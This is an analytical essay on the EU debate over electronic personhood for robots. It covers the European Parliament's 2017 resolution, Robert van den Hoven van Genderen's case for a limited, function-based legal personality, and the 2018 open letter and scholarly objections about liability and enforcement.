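# Robert van den Hoven van Genderen and the EU debate on electronic personhood for robots

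## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status that would treat advanced robots as persons for at least some legal purposes. The robot itself, and not only its maker or owner, could then owe money to someone it had injured. The idea entered European politics with the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, which asked the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, a Dutch legal scholar, argued around the same time that some autonomous systems may need a limited legal personality if society needs them to perform legal acts. In 2018 more than 150 experts urged the Commission to reject the idea of electronic personhood.

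### Persons, acts and liability

Much of the dispute is about the word "person", which has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. This includes human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and also companies. A bakery that is a limited company owns its ovens and owes its own debts, and a customer who breaks a tooth on its bread sues the company rather than its shareholders. Companies have this status, called legal personality, because it is useful, not because anyone thinks they have minds. The status can also be partial, since a company can own land but cannot marry. So the fact that a robot is not human does not settle whether the law should treat it as a person.

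In 2017 the Parliament was mostly concerned with liability for damage caused by robots, rather than with robots performing legal acts. A legal act is an act meant to change legal relations, such as signing a lease or accepting a job. Accidentally knocking over a neighbour's vase also has legal consequences, but it is not a legal act because nobody does it in order to incur a debt.

Ordinarily the neighbour would have to show that whoever broke the vase was at fault, for example through carelessness. Strict liability removes that requirement. In many European countries, a dog's keeper must pay for a bite even if they trained the animal carefully. In paragraph 54 of the resolution, the European Parliament said that strict liability for robots would require the victim to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. EU product liability law, then based on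 a 1985 directive, is also strict, but it requires the victim to prove that the product was defective as well.

### From draft to resolution

The text took two years to write, starting in January 2015, when the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, served as rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through the votes. Her first version, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dates from 31 May 2016 and went much further than the version the Parliament eventually adopted. Delvaux called the ordinary liability rules insufficient and wanted new ones on how to hold a machine "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. She proposed strict liability as the rule. Her electronic persons would have had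 "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage.

The European Parliament's own policy department published a study of the draft that urged members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction".

The committee adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) shows that its members had toned the text down considerably. The committee made electronic personhood something to consider "in the long run" and removed the "specific rights and obligations". Delvaux had declared the ordinary rules insufficient, but the committee only asked whether they were sufficient. It also made strict liability one of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate. The other was "risk management", which places liability on whoever can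 minimise the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person was negligent.

The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* covered the committee vote but described a call for laws on how to hold machines responsible for their "acts or omissions". That call came from the May 2016 draft, and the committee had already replaced it with a question about the liability of "various actors".

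In February, the full Parliament adopted the committee's clause on electronic persons unchanged. Much of the dispute was about other parts of the report. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) led with the defeat of a passage on basic income and quoted a tweet in which Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate. The final text also omits a seventh liability option that the committee had listed, which would have let consumers collectively claim compensation from manufacturers.

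The resolution passed comfortably, but the Parliament's own services give two different results for the final vote. The press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued that afternoon gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as do EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the online summary in its Legislative Observatory, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The Polish edition of the minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (European Parliament, 2017), lists 28 separate roll-call votes on Delvaux's report, the last of them on the resolution as a whole, so one set of figures may well belong to another vote that day. The first count is better supported for the resolution itself.

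The majority adopted a request for legislation, not a law. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal, but the Parliament cannot table one itself. According to the Parliament's press release, the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused. Parltrack, a website that tracks parliamentary files, lists a formal Commission response under a 2017 reference number.

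### The argument for a liability gap

The European Parliament argued in recitals AB to AI of its 2017 resolution that autonomous robots would create a liability gap, in which someone suffers damage but the existing rules identify nobody who must pay. Recitals are the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a resolution.

To follow the Parliament's argument, suppose a delivery robot that adjusts its routes from experience takes a shortcut no one programmed and knocks down a pedestrian. The argument begins with autonomy, which the Parliament defined as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. It called this autonomy purely technological, so the argument does not depend on robots having minds. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user (recital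 AB). This raises the question whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one (recital AC).

Under existing fault-based rules, a person is liable only if the robot's behaviour can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided the harm (recital AD). The delivery robot's owner followed the manual and its programmer wrote sound code, and neither could have predicted the shortcut. The Parliament concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" in cases like this, because they would not make it possible to identify who must compensate the victim (recital AF).

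The pedestrian could instead try a product liability claim, but would have to prove the injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two. The Parliament read the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects (recital AH), and a robot that learns may have had none when it left the factory. The Parliament expected the new generation of robots to learn from their own varying experience and behave in ways nobody could foresee, so it concluded that the existing framework would not cover the damage they cause (recital AI).

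Recital AG describes a separate problem with contracts. The Parliament thought that machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms, conclude agreements and decide whether to carry them out make the traditional contract rules inapplicable. This part of the resolution is closest to van den Hoven van Genderen's concern with legal acts, but the Parliament did little with it. The operative paragraphs on liability are almost entirely about damage.

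The recitals themselves weaken the argument. In recital AD, the Parliament accepted that the law could make a robot's maker, owner, operator or user strictly liable for what the robot does or fails to do. In recital AE, it accepted that product liability and the rules on harmful use already apply to damage caused by robots or AI. If the owner of the delivery robot is strictly liable, the owner pays even if the shortcut was unforeseeable, just as the keeper of the dog pays. The gap therefore exists only where the law still requires fault or a defect and no strict liability rule applies. That may cover many cases, but it is much narrower than the unqualified "will not suffice" of recital AF, and a legislator could close it by making a human or a company liable.

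Recital AH also contains a slip that makes the gap look wider than it is. The Parliament inferred from the difficulty of proving a defect that strict liability "may not be sufficient", but strict liability as paragraph 54 describes it requires no proof of a defect. The Parliament's 2016 draft used "strict liability or liability without fault" only as a label in brackets for what the 1985 directive does, and the phrase became part of the conclusion during amendment.

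### The six options

Before listing its options, the European Parliament set some limits. Paragraph 52 said that, whatever solution the EU chose, the law should not restrict the type or amount of damages a victim could recover merely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm. This rule did not cover damage to property, so an injured pedestrian could claim in full, but compensation for a crushed bicycle might be capped.

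In paragraph 56, the Parliament proposed that liability should be proportional to the instructions a person gave the robot and to the robot's autonomy, and that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the length of the training. For now, it added, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Under the Parliament's earlier draft, everyone else's responsibility would have decreased as the robot's autonomy increased. A large share of the responsibility for a very autonomous robot would then have had no human to bear it, and an electronic person would have been the natural candidate. The adopted text removed much of this reason for creating electronic persons.

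Paragraph 59 then asks the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions", and gives six as examples:

- (a) Compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, where relevant and necessary. Producers or owners would take out cover, as car owners do. The Parliament noted in paragraph 57 that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas a scheme for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.
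- (b) A compensation fund with a wider purpose than paying victims whom no insurance covers. The adopted sentence promises that the fund would "not only" do this and then stops, without naming the other purpose. The 2016 draft had named it: the fund could make investments and receive donations, or take in payments that robots earned for their services.
- (c) Limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund, and also for those who jointly take out insurance.
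- (d) A choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot goes on the market and regular contributions during its lifetime.
- (e) A public register in which each robot has a number that links it to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who contributes to the fund and where its liability for property damage ends.
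- (f) In the long run, a legal status of their own for robots. At least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become electronic persons with a duty to make good the damage they cause. The status might also apply wherever robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

The first five options work without any new kind of legal person. People and companies pay the premiums and contributions, and the insurer or the fund pays the victim. Still, a robot with its own fund, an entry in a public register and backers with limited liability already looks rather like the bakery company. Options (b) to (e) would largely create this arrangement, and option (f) would add the legal status.

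Personhood was thus one of several options for the Commission to study in an impact assessment, and the Parliament did not include it in the law it requested. In paragraph 65, it asked for a directive that follows the recommendations in the resolution's annex, which include compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but do not mention electronic persons. At least one supporter, the socialist member Andrejs Mamikins, gave the idea more weight. In his explanation of vote, he presented electronic personality as a way to compensate victims when no human can be held fully responsible (European Parliament, 2017).

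The resolution does not make clear how electronic personhood would have worked. Option (f) gives electronic persons one duty, to pay for damage, and no stated rights. Presumably a robot could own money to pay with, but the Parliament did not say so, or say whether a robot could sue or who would represent it in court. It also did not define which robots counted as the "most sophisticated". The closest it came was the list of features of a "smart robot" in paragraph 1, which makes the ability to learn optional but requires "at least a minor physical support". A program that negotiates contracts from a server might therefore not have qualified, even though the Parliament raised that case in recital AG.

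## Van den Hoven van Genderen's case for a limited legal personality

Before becoming an academic, Robert van den Hoven van Genderen worked in telecoms, including as director of regulatory affairs at British Telecom. He directed the internet law institute of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam until 2022 and has worked for the University of Lapland since 2019, according to *Speakers*, a 2023 conference page from Lapland. His interest in robots predates Delvaux's draft. In *Machine medical ethics and robot law* (2015), he asked who is responsible when a surgical laser cuts in the wrong place because of an internet fault outside the surgeon's control.

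Van den Hoven van Genderen made his main argument for legal personality in *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*, which came out on 23 February 2017, a week after the Parliament's vote. He consulted his online sources on 13 February and cites Delvaux's draft of May 2016 and the committee's report of January 2017, so the paper isn't a response to the adopted resolution. His emphasis differs from the Parliament's, since he starts with robots that buy things, make agreements and represent people.

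### From trading companies to care robots

Van den Hoven van Genderen begins his argument with history. Law started as a set of rules between human beings, but lawmakers have repeatedly added other kinds of legal persons when society had a use for them. He mentions the foundations that maintained temples in ancient Egypt and the Roman *universitates personarum*, bodies with their own identity and legal personality. His favourite example is the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which he calls the first multinational corporation and a clear case of law adapting to social and economic needs.

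The powers of these artificial persons have always differed. A foundation has different powers from a limited company, and he thinks purpose and function explain the difference. A company's owners can sell it, split it or wind it up, which nobody may do to a human being, and he expects that owners could do the same to any robot with legal status. Even among humans, the law gives children, doctors, journalists and secret service officers different rights and powers. He concludes that no single regime could fit every robot "from vacuum cleaner to sex robot", and that a robot's status should depend on its role.

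This reasoning does not require proof that robots have minds. Van den Hoven van Genderen discusses souls, free will and intelligence at some length, drawing on *Bicentennial Man*, a film in which a robot asks a court to recognise it as human. But he calls the argument from autonomy and free will "certainly not watertight" and says that an artificial entity will not have the same rights as a natural person. He has in mind a status for certain tasks, more like a company's than a citizen's.

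Suppose a social service sends a care robot to someone who can no longer manage alone. The robot runs the household, orders products and services, analyses medical problems and eventually carries out medical procedures. In a simpler case, a search robot exchanges codes with another program online and reserves a seat without any human confirming it. Van den Hoven van Genderen compares robots like these to employees with a mandate to represent their organisation. If a robot acts with the intention of changing legal relations, he argues, it must have some legal status beyond that of an object.

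In the article, I find no explanation of what it would mean for a reservation program to have such an intention, and the conclusion doesn't follow without that explanation.

A vending machine can sell drinks without being a legal person because each sale binds whoever runs the machine. In the same way, the care robot's grocery order can bind the social service, which is the party the grocer would want to sue anyway. Van den Hoven van Genderen accepts that this works as long as people can find out who the user or owner is and agree on who is responsible. He expects both to become harder as autonomous systems deal with each other. He may be right, but a register of users would solve the problem of the unknown user at least as directly as a new kind of legal person would.

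He nevertheless concludes that whether robots should have legal personality depends on "the actual social necessity". His test is whether a future society can function without any form of legal personality for autonomous artificial entities. If it can, robots remain objects. He finds it conceivable that social robots and law enforcement robots will need some form of legal personality for their work, but only if this is socially and legally necessary. Legislators could then amend existing law or create a separate, sui generis status. He also suggests that rules for self-learning algorithms should perhaps come first.

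"Necessity" is ambiguous here. It could mean only that society finds robot persons useful, in which case almost any convenience would justify a new legal person. It could also mean that society would be unable to function without them. That test is very hard to pass, and the historical examples don't support it. Seventeenth-century Dutch society could have functioned without the East India Company, but it was enough that merchants and the state found the company useful. He uses both standards, since he also writes of giving robots whatever degree of personality society considers useful.

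He was less careful five weeks later in *Artificial people* (2017), an article for general readers on Robohub. He wrote that a care robot must make arrangements with doctors and suppliers, and that this "cannot be without any acceptance of legal personality". He had treated this as an open question in the earlier article, and he gave no new argument for asserting it.

His proposal also covers a different set of machines from the Parliament's. He rejects a definition of robots that requires them to look like humans and prefers one that includes purely virtual agents, so a program on a server could qualify. But he thinks the question of personality doesn't arise for a robot that lacks autonomy. Such a robot is a product, and whoever controls it is responsible for it.

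### Slaves and guardians

Van den Hoven van Genderen uses Roman slavery to show what a status between object and full person might look like. Other legal scholars had been making this comparison since at least 2001. Slaves were property, but he points out that they could represent their masters, carry out legal transactions independently and appear in court as witnesses. A master could also free a slave. The comparison is about legal technique and doesn't imply that robots suffer as slaves did.

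The comparison with Roman slaves is not enough to support Van den Hoven van Genderen's case for legal personality. Slaves made contracts for others without being legal persons, and a robot that resembles them in this respect can do the same.

Pagallo (2018), a legal scholar at the University of Turin, argues that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal agenthood, the capacity to act with legal effect, with legal personhood. He wants lawmakers to consider new forms of accountability for robots in contracts and business, possibly including agenthood, but rejects full legal personhood for the foreseeable future. His position may be closer to van den Hoven van Genderen's than their terms suggest, because van den Hoven van Genderen wants only "a certain degree" of personality. They would still disagree if that degree of personality let a robot owe its own debts.

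Guardianship is the more promising comparison. An adult who loses the mental capacity to manage their affairs remains a person, but a guardian takes over their legal decisions. Van den Hoven van Genderen thinks a similar restriction could serve as a "safety valve" for robots with a more independent status. If a robot developed in the wrong direction, the law could put it back under a guardian or receiver, who would monitor it and guide its development.

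This partly answers the worry that a robot with legal status would escape human control, since the status would be revocable in practice. But he doesn't say who could ask for a guardian, who would pay for one, or whether the guardian would be liable for what the robot did next. A court may also take weeks to appoint a guardian, while a purchasing program could make thousands of contracts in an afternoon. If every robot had a guardian from the start, the guardian would be much like an ordinary operator, and it would be unclear what the robot's legal status added.

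He takes a further safeguard from company law. Directors and shareholders supervise a company, and directors can be personally liable for company actions they were responsible for. He says this "seems to apply" to AI and robots as well. On that view, making a robot a legal person would not automatically free the people behind it from liability.

### The formula and the Turing test

Van den Hoven van Genderen also offers a formula for deciding when a robot is suitable for legal personality:

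R = ai.mn > hi = rp

In a note, he explains that legal personality becomes necessary when a robot's autonomous artificial intelligence, multiplied by social demand, exceeds human intelligence. Some of the letters seem to be Dutch abbreviations: "Mn" could stand for *maatschappelijke noodzaak* (social necessity) and "rp" for *rechtspersoonlijkheid* (legal personality).

The formula correctly reflects his view that autonomy alone is not enough for legal status. If there is no demand for a robot to have that status, the left-hand side is zero and the robot doesn't qualify, however clever it is.

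Otherwise it doesn't work as a test, because its terms have no units. Suppose human intelligence counts as 1 and a simple booking program scores 0.1. If social demand for the program is 20, the product is 2, and the program qualifies for personality. If demand instead runs from 0 to 1, multiplying by it can never raise a robot's score, so only a robot more intelligent than a human could qualify. A care robot at 0.8 would fail even if every hospital in Europe depended on it. The result depends on the choice of scale, and he gives no reason for choosing one over another.

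He presents the formula as a simplification, and in prose he states a better rule, that legal status depends on both the degree of autonomy and social need. A legislator could set a separate minimum for each, so that great social need couldn't make up for low autonomy. Human intelligence is also an odd threshold, because his historical argument depends on the Dutch East India Company having legal personality without any intelligence of its own.

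In the February article, van den Hoven van Genderen calls for "some form of certification" to determine whether an autonomous robot can be accepted to perform legal acts. A robot that met the threshold would probably still need this certificate. The acts it could perform would depend on its function, so presumably a care robot's certificate might cover buying medicine but not selling the patient's house. He doesn't say who would issue certificates or what a robot would have to demonstrate.

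In the Robohub article, he is more specific and requires the robot to perform above the level of the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950, and a machine passes if a human questioner can't tell it from a person. The robot should also have a "socially acceptable dynamic intelligence" and understand moral and legal norms. Once certified, it would be "an equal partner in performing legal acts".

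In February he had written that passing the Turing test would not in itself create any legal responsibilities. The two statements are compatible, because a test can be necessary without being sufficient. But the test is a poor condition for certification. In the February article he expected virtually every robot to be able to pass it, then or in the near future, so it would exclude very few. It could also exclude the search robots that reserve a seat by exchanging codes, which may be unable to hold a conversation but are among his main examples of machines that perform legal acts. A certificate for these robots would be more useful if it showed that they stay within their instructions and keep reliable records.

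### Who pays in the meantime

Van den Hoven van Genderen's view of liability is more conventional than his title suggests. He sees no need to change a robot's legal position as long as someone can trace its act to a responsible person. The robot remains a product and an object, and product liability applies if it is defective. He follows Voulon, who wrote a 2010 Amsterdam dissertation on automated contracts, in attributing any legal effect of an autonomous system to the person or company that decided to put it into service.

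In the case of the delivery robot and the injured pedestrian, this would attribute the robot's action to the shop that sent it out, even though the shop had neither programmed nor expected the shortcut. If attribution also means that the shop must pay, the pedestrian can claim compensation from it, so there is no liability gap.

But he adds that liability could vary with the degree of control, which brings the gap back. The shop has little control over a robot that chooses its own routes, so it would owe only part of the damage. Unless someone else paid the rest, the pedestrian would not be fully compensated. Delvaux's 2016 draft had the same problem.

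He also compares a malfunctioning robot to a human representative who loses their reason, in which case the law may annul what the representative did. He suggests that a malfunction could likewise reduce the liability of the person who deployed the robot, or even clear everyone involved. This makes some sense for a contract, since both sides can return what they received. It doesn't help the pedestrian with a broken leg, because annulment can't undo an injury.

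He also doubted that producers would keep accepting the risk. He noted that makers of self-driving cars such as Google, Volvo and Tesla were then willing to take responsibility for errors in their systems, and that refusing would have been bad public relations. He expected them to stop because of the technical and financial burden, and because the producer would less and less often be the only cause of the damage. A self-driving car may depend on road managers, other motorists, a weather service, the designer of its learning algorithm and outside suppliers of data. His view is reasonable as a prediction of what companies will volunteer to pay, but less useful for predicting what they will have to pay, since strict liability doesn't depend on the producer's consent.

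Van den Hoven van Genderen writes that the autonomous system itself "can never bear any legal responsibility" until it has a degree of legal personality. That is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that a robot should owe debts. A victim can't collect from a robot that has no money, and the article doesn't explain how robots would come to own anything. The Parliament's options for insurance and compensation funds offered a way to pay victims without giving robots legal personality.

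### His position after the resolution

Van den Hoven van Genderen returned to the subject several times after the Parliament's vote. In *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* (2018), he discussed the need for "a certain legal personhood" in connection with civil and even criminal liability, taking the Parliament's proposals into account. He also suggested that people hesitate to give AI legal personality because they fear losing control and are convinced of their own superiority. These motives may well explain some of the resistance, but they don't show that the legal objections are wrong.

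He still had a separate status in mind after the open letter against electronic personhood, which the RENFORCE Blog dates to March 2018. In *Robo Sapiens and Data Protection*, published that May, he mentioned "a sui generis law on legal personhood" alongside built-in data protection. He added that lawmakers should create non-discrimination rules to prevent a division between people with and without technological enhancements.

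His 2019 chapter, *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?*, cites the adopted resolution and quotes one of the letter's objections in a note. The objection is that a robot's status can't derive from that of a natural person, because the robot would then hold human rights such as the right to dignity. This has little force against his 2017 proposal, which already denied artificial entities the same rights as natural persons. Another note quotes the committee's plan for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund. These quotations don't show that he agreed with the objection or supported the plan, or that he saw the plan as an alternative to personality.

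Van den Hoven van Genderen's case in 2017 depended mainly on what robots do, but the 2019 chapter puts more weight on whether they could have minds. He asks whether robots would need some legal capacity if they became sentient, or whether AI will always resemble the person in the Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. If sentience became a requirement, his argument would lose its strongest point, which is that companies became legal persons without being sentient.

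By 2022 he was applying the idea to intellectual property. In *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property rights*, he and Rosa Maria Ballardini, a law professor at the University of Lapland, examined whether AI systems could be legal persons for that purpose and whether systems that function independently might need a new sui generis status. They argued that the need to regulate AI entities grows as meaningful human control declines. This suggests that he still took the proposal seriously, though examining whether a new status might be needed is weaker than claiming that it is.

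No known statement of his from 2020 to 2026 withdraws the 2017 proposal. His more recent criticism of EU law concerns other matters. In *AI and Emotional data between the Scylla and Charybdis of European Regulation* (2024), he and Ballardini warned against regulation that discourages AI development to avoid unknown risks. In the blog post *Sustainability of the Law, a LOST Cause?* (October 2025), he complained that the EU's AI Act contains uncertain definitions and so invites conflict. A law that made robots persons whenever there was a "social necessity" would be open to the same complaint.

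## The 2018 open letter and the case against electronic persons

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the open letter in March 2018. She had published a book on the law and ethics of civil robotics the year before, and she sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. The Commission was then drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and she feared that it would take up the idea of legal personality for robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to help her "fight against this drift". She overstated the Parliament's position by telling them it had proposed adopting legal personality for robots, when it had only requested a study.

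More than 100 people had signed when she sent out that call. On 11 April, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018) counted 156 experts from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. Two days later, *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (Hansens) reported 162, and by 8 June the RENFORCE Blog had counted 257. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) gives the highest known figure, 285, based on a visit to the letter's website in September 2025. Because supporters could add their names online, these numbers show how widely the letter circulated among people who agreed with it, but not what European roboticists thought as a group.

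In the full text of the letter, reprinted with 220 names in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories called for EU rules that would keep citizens safe while encouraging innovation. They wanted lawmakers to consider the psychological, social and ethical effects of robots as well as the economic ones, and to make the protection of users and third parties central to every provision. They didn't say who should pay when a robot injures someone. Delcker reported that they considered the existing civil law rules sufficient, but I can't find that claim in the reprinted text, where they only deny that liability would be impossible to prove.

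The letter may have had more than one version. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quoted a sentence calling the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", which is also missing from the reprint.

### The technical argument

On technical grounds, the signatories thought the Parliament had justified electronic persons with the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous, self-learning robots. They blamed an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in the English wording quoted by Gizmodo, as well as a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning, and a picture of robots drawn too much from science fiction and sensational press reports. The Parliament's own policy department had made a similar complaint about science fiction in 2016.

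Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, gave Delcker the example of Sophia, a humanoid show robot. He said that lawmakers believe what they see when shown such machines, because they aren't engineers. This may be true in general, but Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen in October 2017, eight months after the Parliament's vote, so that stunt can't have misled the members who voted.

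The letter contains no examples, such as an accident in which investigators traced a learning robot's behaviour back to its maker. Pointing to the limits of robots in 2018 was also a weak reply to a paragraph about "the long run". Alexander and colleagues describe today's AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, so an argument based on robots' modest capabilities is now much less convincing.

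A better argument is that robots' unpredictability doesn't call for a new kind of person, and this argument doesn't become weaker as robots improve. Kate Darling, an expert in robot ethics who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, but nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

One signatory explained on the RENFORCE Blog why a seminar at Utrecht University on 28 May 2018 had led to the decision to sign. The signatory asked how anyone could tell that a computer was taking decisions, as the Parliament's definition of autonomy required. Even the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, might qualify. The objection is good because a legal status that depends on autonomy needs a test that a court can apply, and the Parliament had not supplied one.

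The signatory also doubted that ideas like responsibility and damage could apply to robots, because those ideas are tied to human feeling and pain. But the same argument would exclude companies, and courts routinely order companies to pay damages even though companies feel no pain.

### Three rejected models

The signatories' legal argument begins with the claim that any form of legal personality for robots is inappropriate. They defended this claim by rejecting three existing models for such a status.

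The first was the natural person. If the law modelled a robot's status on a human being's, they argued, the robot would have rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, which would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They didn't explain where the contradiction lies. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the argument was circular, because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. The Utrecht signatory suggested a possible reason, that robots' rights might restrict people's rights. If a delivery robot had a right to its own integrity, the shop might not be allowed to scrap it. But Hughes had already pointed out that all rights can conflict with other people's rights. In any case, the Parliament had not proposed human rights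 for robots.

The signatories also rejected the company as a model for robot personhood, arguing that a company's legal status implies that human beings stand behind it to represent and direct it, which "is not the case for a robot". This is hard to reconcile with their technical argument. If victims can trace the damage to a maker or operator, somebody does stand behind the robot, and if they can't, the Parliament was right to worry about a liability gap.

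The signatories could reply that a maker may be responsible for a robot without directing it day to day the way a board directs a company. The distinction is fair, but a legislator could require every electronic person to have a human director.

The last model was the trust, in which one person, the trustee, manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories called trusts extremely complex and said that they would not solve the question of liability. They also objected that a human trustee would still be responsible for the robot in the last resort, although they had rejected the company model because no human stands behind a robot. A responsible trustee is a drawback only if the aim is to do without human responsibility, and is an advantage to someone who wants victims to have a person to sue.

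### Whether a fourth model escapes

Van den Hoven van Genderen's sui generis status, which limits a robot's rights to those its function requires, is not one of these three models. Strictly speaking, the Parliament's status is not one either, since paragraph 59(f) refers to a "specific legal status for robots". Rejecting three models rules out a fourth only if it shares their faults or if no fourth is possible, and the signatories showed neither. Even sympathetic readers took the argument more narrowly. The RENFORCE Blog summarised it as an objection to personality "at least insofar as we rely on existing legal personality models". Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that signed the letter, also described it as objecting to personality based on existing law.

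The human rights objection doesn't affect a status that carries no human rights, but the objections to using companies and trusts as models can be developed into a better argument. Any robot with its own legal status would need someone to receive its court papers, defend it and manage its money. If a person does all this, as with van den Hoven van Genderen's guardians, the robot's status seems to add little. Without such a person, a claimant may have no one to deal with.

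This still doesn't show that a fourth model is impossible. Companies have humans behind them too, and their separate status is useful because it keeps the company's money apart from its owners'. But van den Hoven van Genderen would have to name a comparable benefit for robots.

### Delvaux's reply

Mady Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April. According to Hansens, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She added that she herself preferred the resolution's risk-management approach to a legal status.

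Six days later, she explained the purpose of electronic personhood in Leaders League's interview *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She said that if a robot was so autonomous that no one could be held liable for an accident, its "e-personality" could be used to raise a fund for victims. It would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies". Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, made the same comparison when she spoke to Delcker, and said that it "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot". Other supporters suggested compulsory insurance, funded by any wealth a robot accumulated.

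This answers the human rights objection but is a weak defence of electronic personhood itself. Delvaux told Delcker that she wasn't sure the status was a good idea and that her main goal had been to start a public debate. She also acknowledged, in Leaders League, the criticism that companies might no longer answer for their products and might be tempted to take bigger risks.

### Persons without money, persons beyond reach

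That criticism is more serious than anything in the letter's three-model argument. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. In TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), Sanja Dogramadzi, a medical roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, gave a similar reason for signing, that the creators of AI are "solely responsible" for what it does. Oddly, the letter itself doesn't mention that manufacturers might escape liability.

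Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, a computer scientist and two legal scholars, had worked out this objection in 2017. They accepted that a legislator can make a robot a legal person and choose its rights and duties, but they worried about what would happen when somebody tried to enforce those duties.

One danger is that a legal person cannot pay its debts. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states, ran up debts while trying to control the world tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims because their contracts were with the Council, not the states. Another danger is that a legal person has money but is hard to sue. The United Nations can bring claims against states, but the three scholars found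 no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

An electronic person could have either fault. Suppose the delivery robot has €5,000 in its account and the pedestrian's injuries cost €200,000. If only the robot owes the debt, the shop can keep its money and buy another robot. Courts can disregard a company's separate status and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do. If nobody directs a robot after its release, it might not be clear whom to hold liable.

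Unlike the letter's argument, this one also applies to a sui generis status. Because such a status would be new, courts would have few precedents for holding the people behind the robot liable, and a lack of precedents was one of the creditors' problems in the Tin Council case. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also conceded that very careful planning might make robots accountable. Their argument therefore supports refusing to create electronic persons until the law settles who funds them and how to sue them. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that purely synthetic entities should never become legal persons.

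### Agents without personhood

Pagallo thinks that Bryson and her co-authors confuse legal agenthood with legal personhood, a mistake he often finds in this debate. Neither depends on the other. Children are legal persons although they can't run a business, and the European Union existed for almost two decades without its own legal personality. He opposes personhood for today's robots because none is conscious or can suffer, but he sees no such obstacle to agenthood.

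One of his models is the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave. Similarly, a shop could set aside €10,000 for its purchasing robot and record the amount in a public register, so that suppliers would know how much money was available to pay them. Pagallo also argues against leaving the law as it is, because when harm results from many small actions by people and computers, it can be so hard to establish who knew what that everyone escapes responsibility.

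His distinction is useful, but a *peculium* can still run out, just as an electronic person's funds can, and calling the robot an agent leaves the supplier no better off. Pagallo treats this as an empirical matter and recommends trials in special zones like the one Japan set up in Tsukuba in 2011. That zone was meant to study safety governance and tax rules, so it would not necessarily show whether injured people get paid.

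Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, comes close to Pagallo's position, although he considers long-discarded slave law a poor foundation for it. A law professor at the National University of Singapore, he argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He also improves on the letter's objection to the company model, because his version doesn't require the implausible claim that robots have nobody behind them. A company's decisions can ultimately be traced to the human beings who make it up, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand what it does. Making the system a person would let them use it to avoid responsibility.

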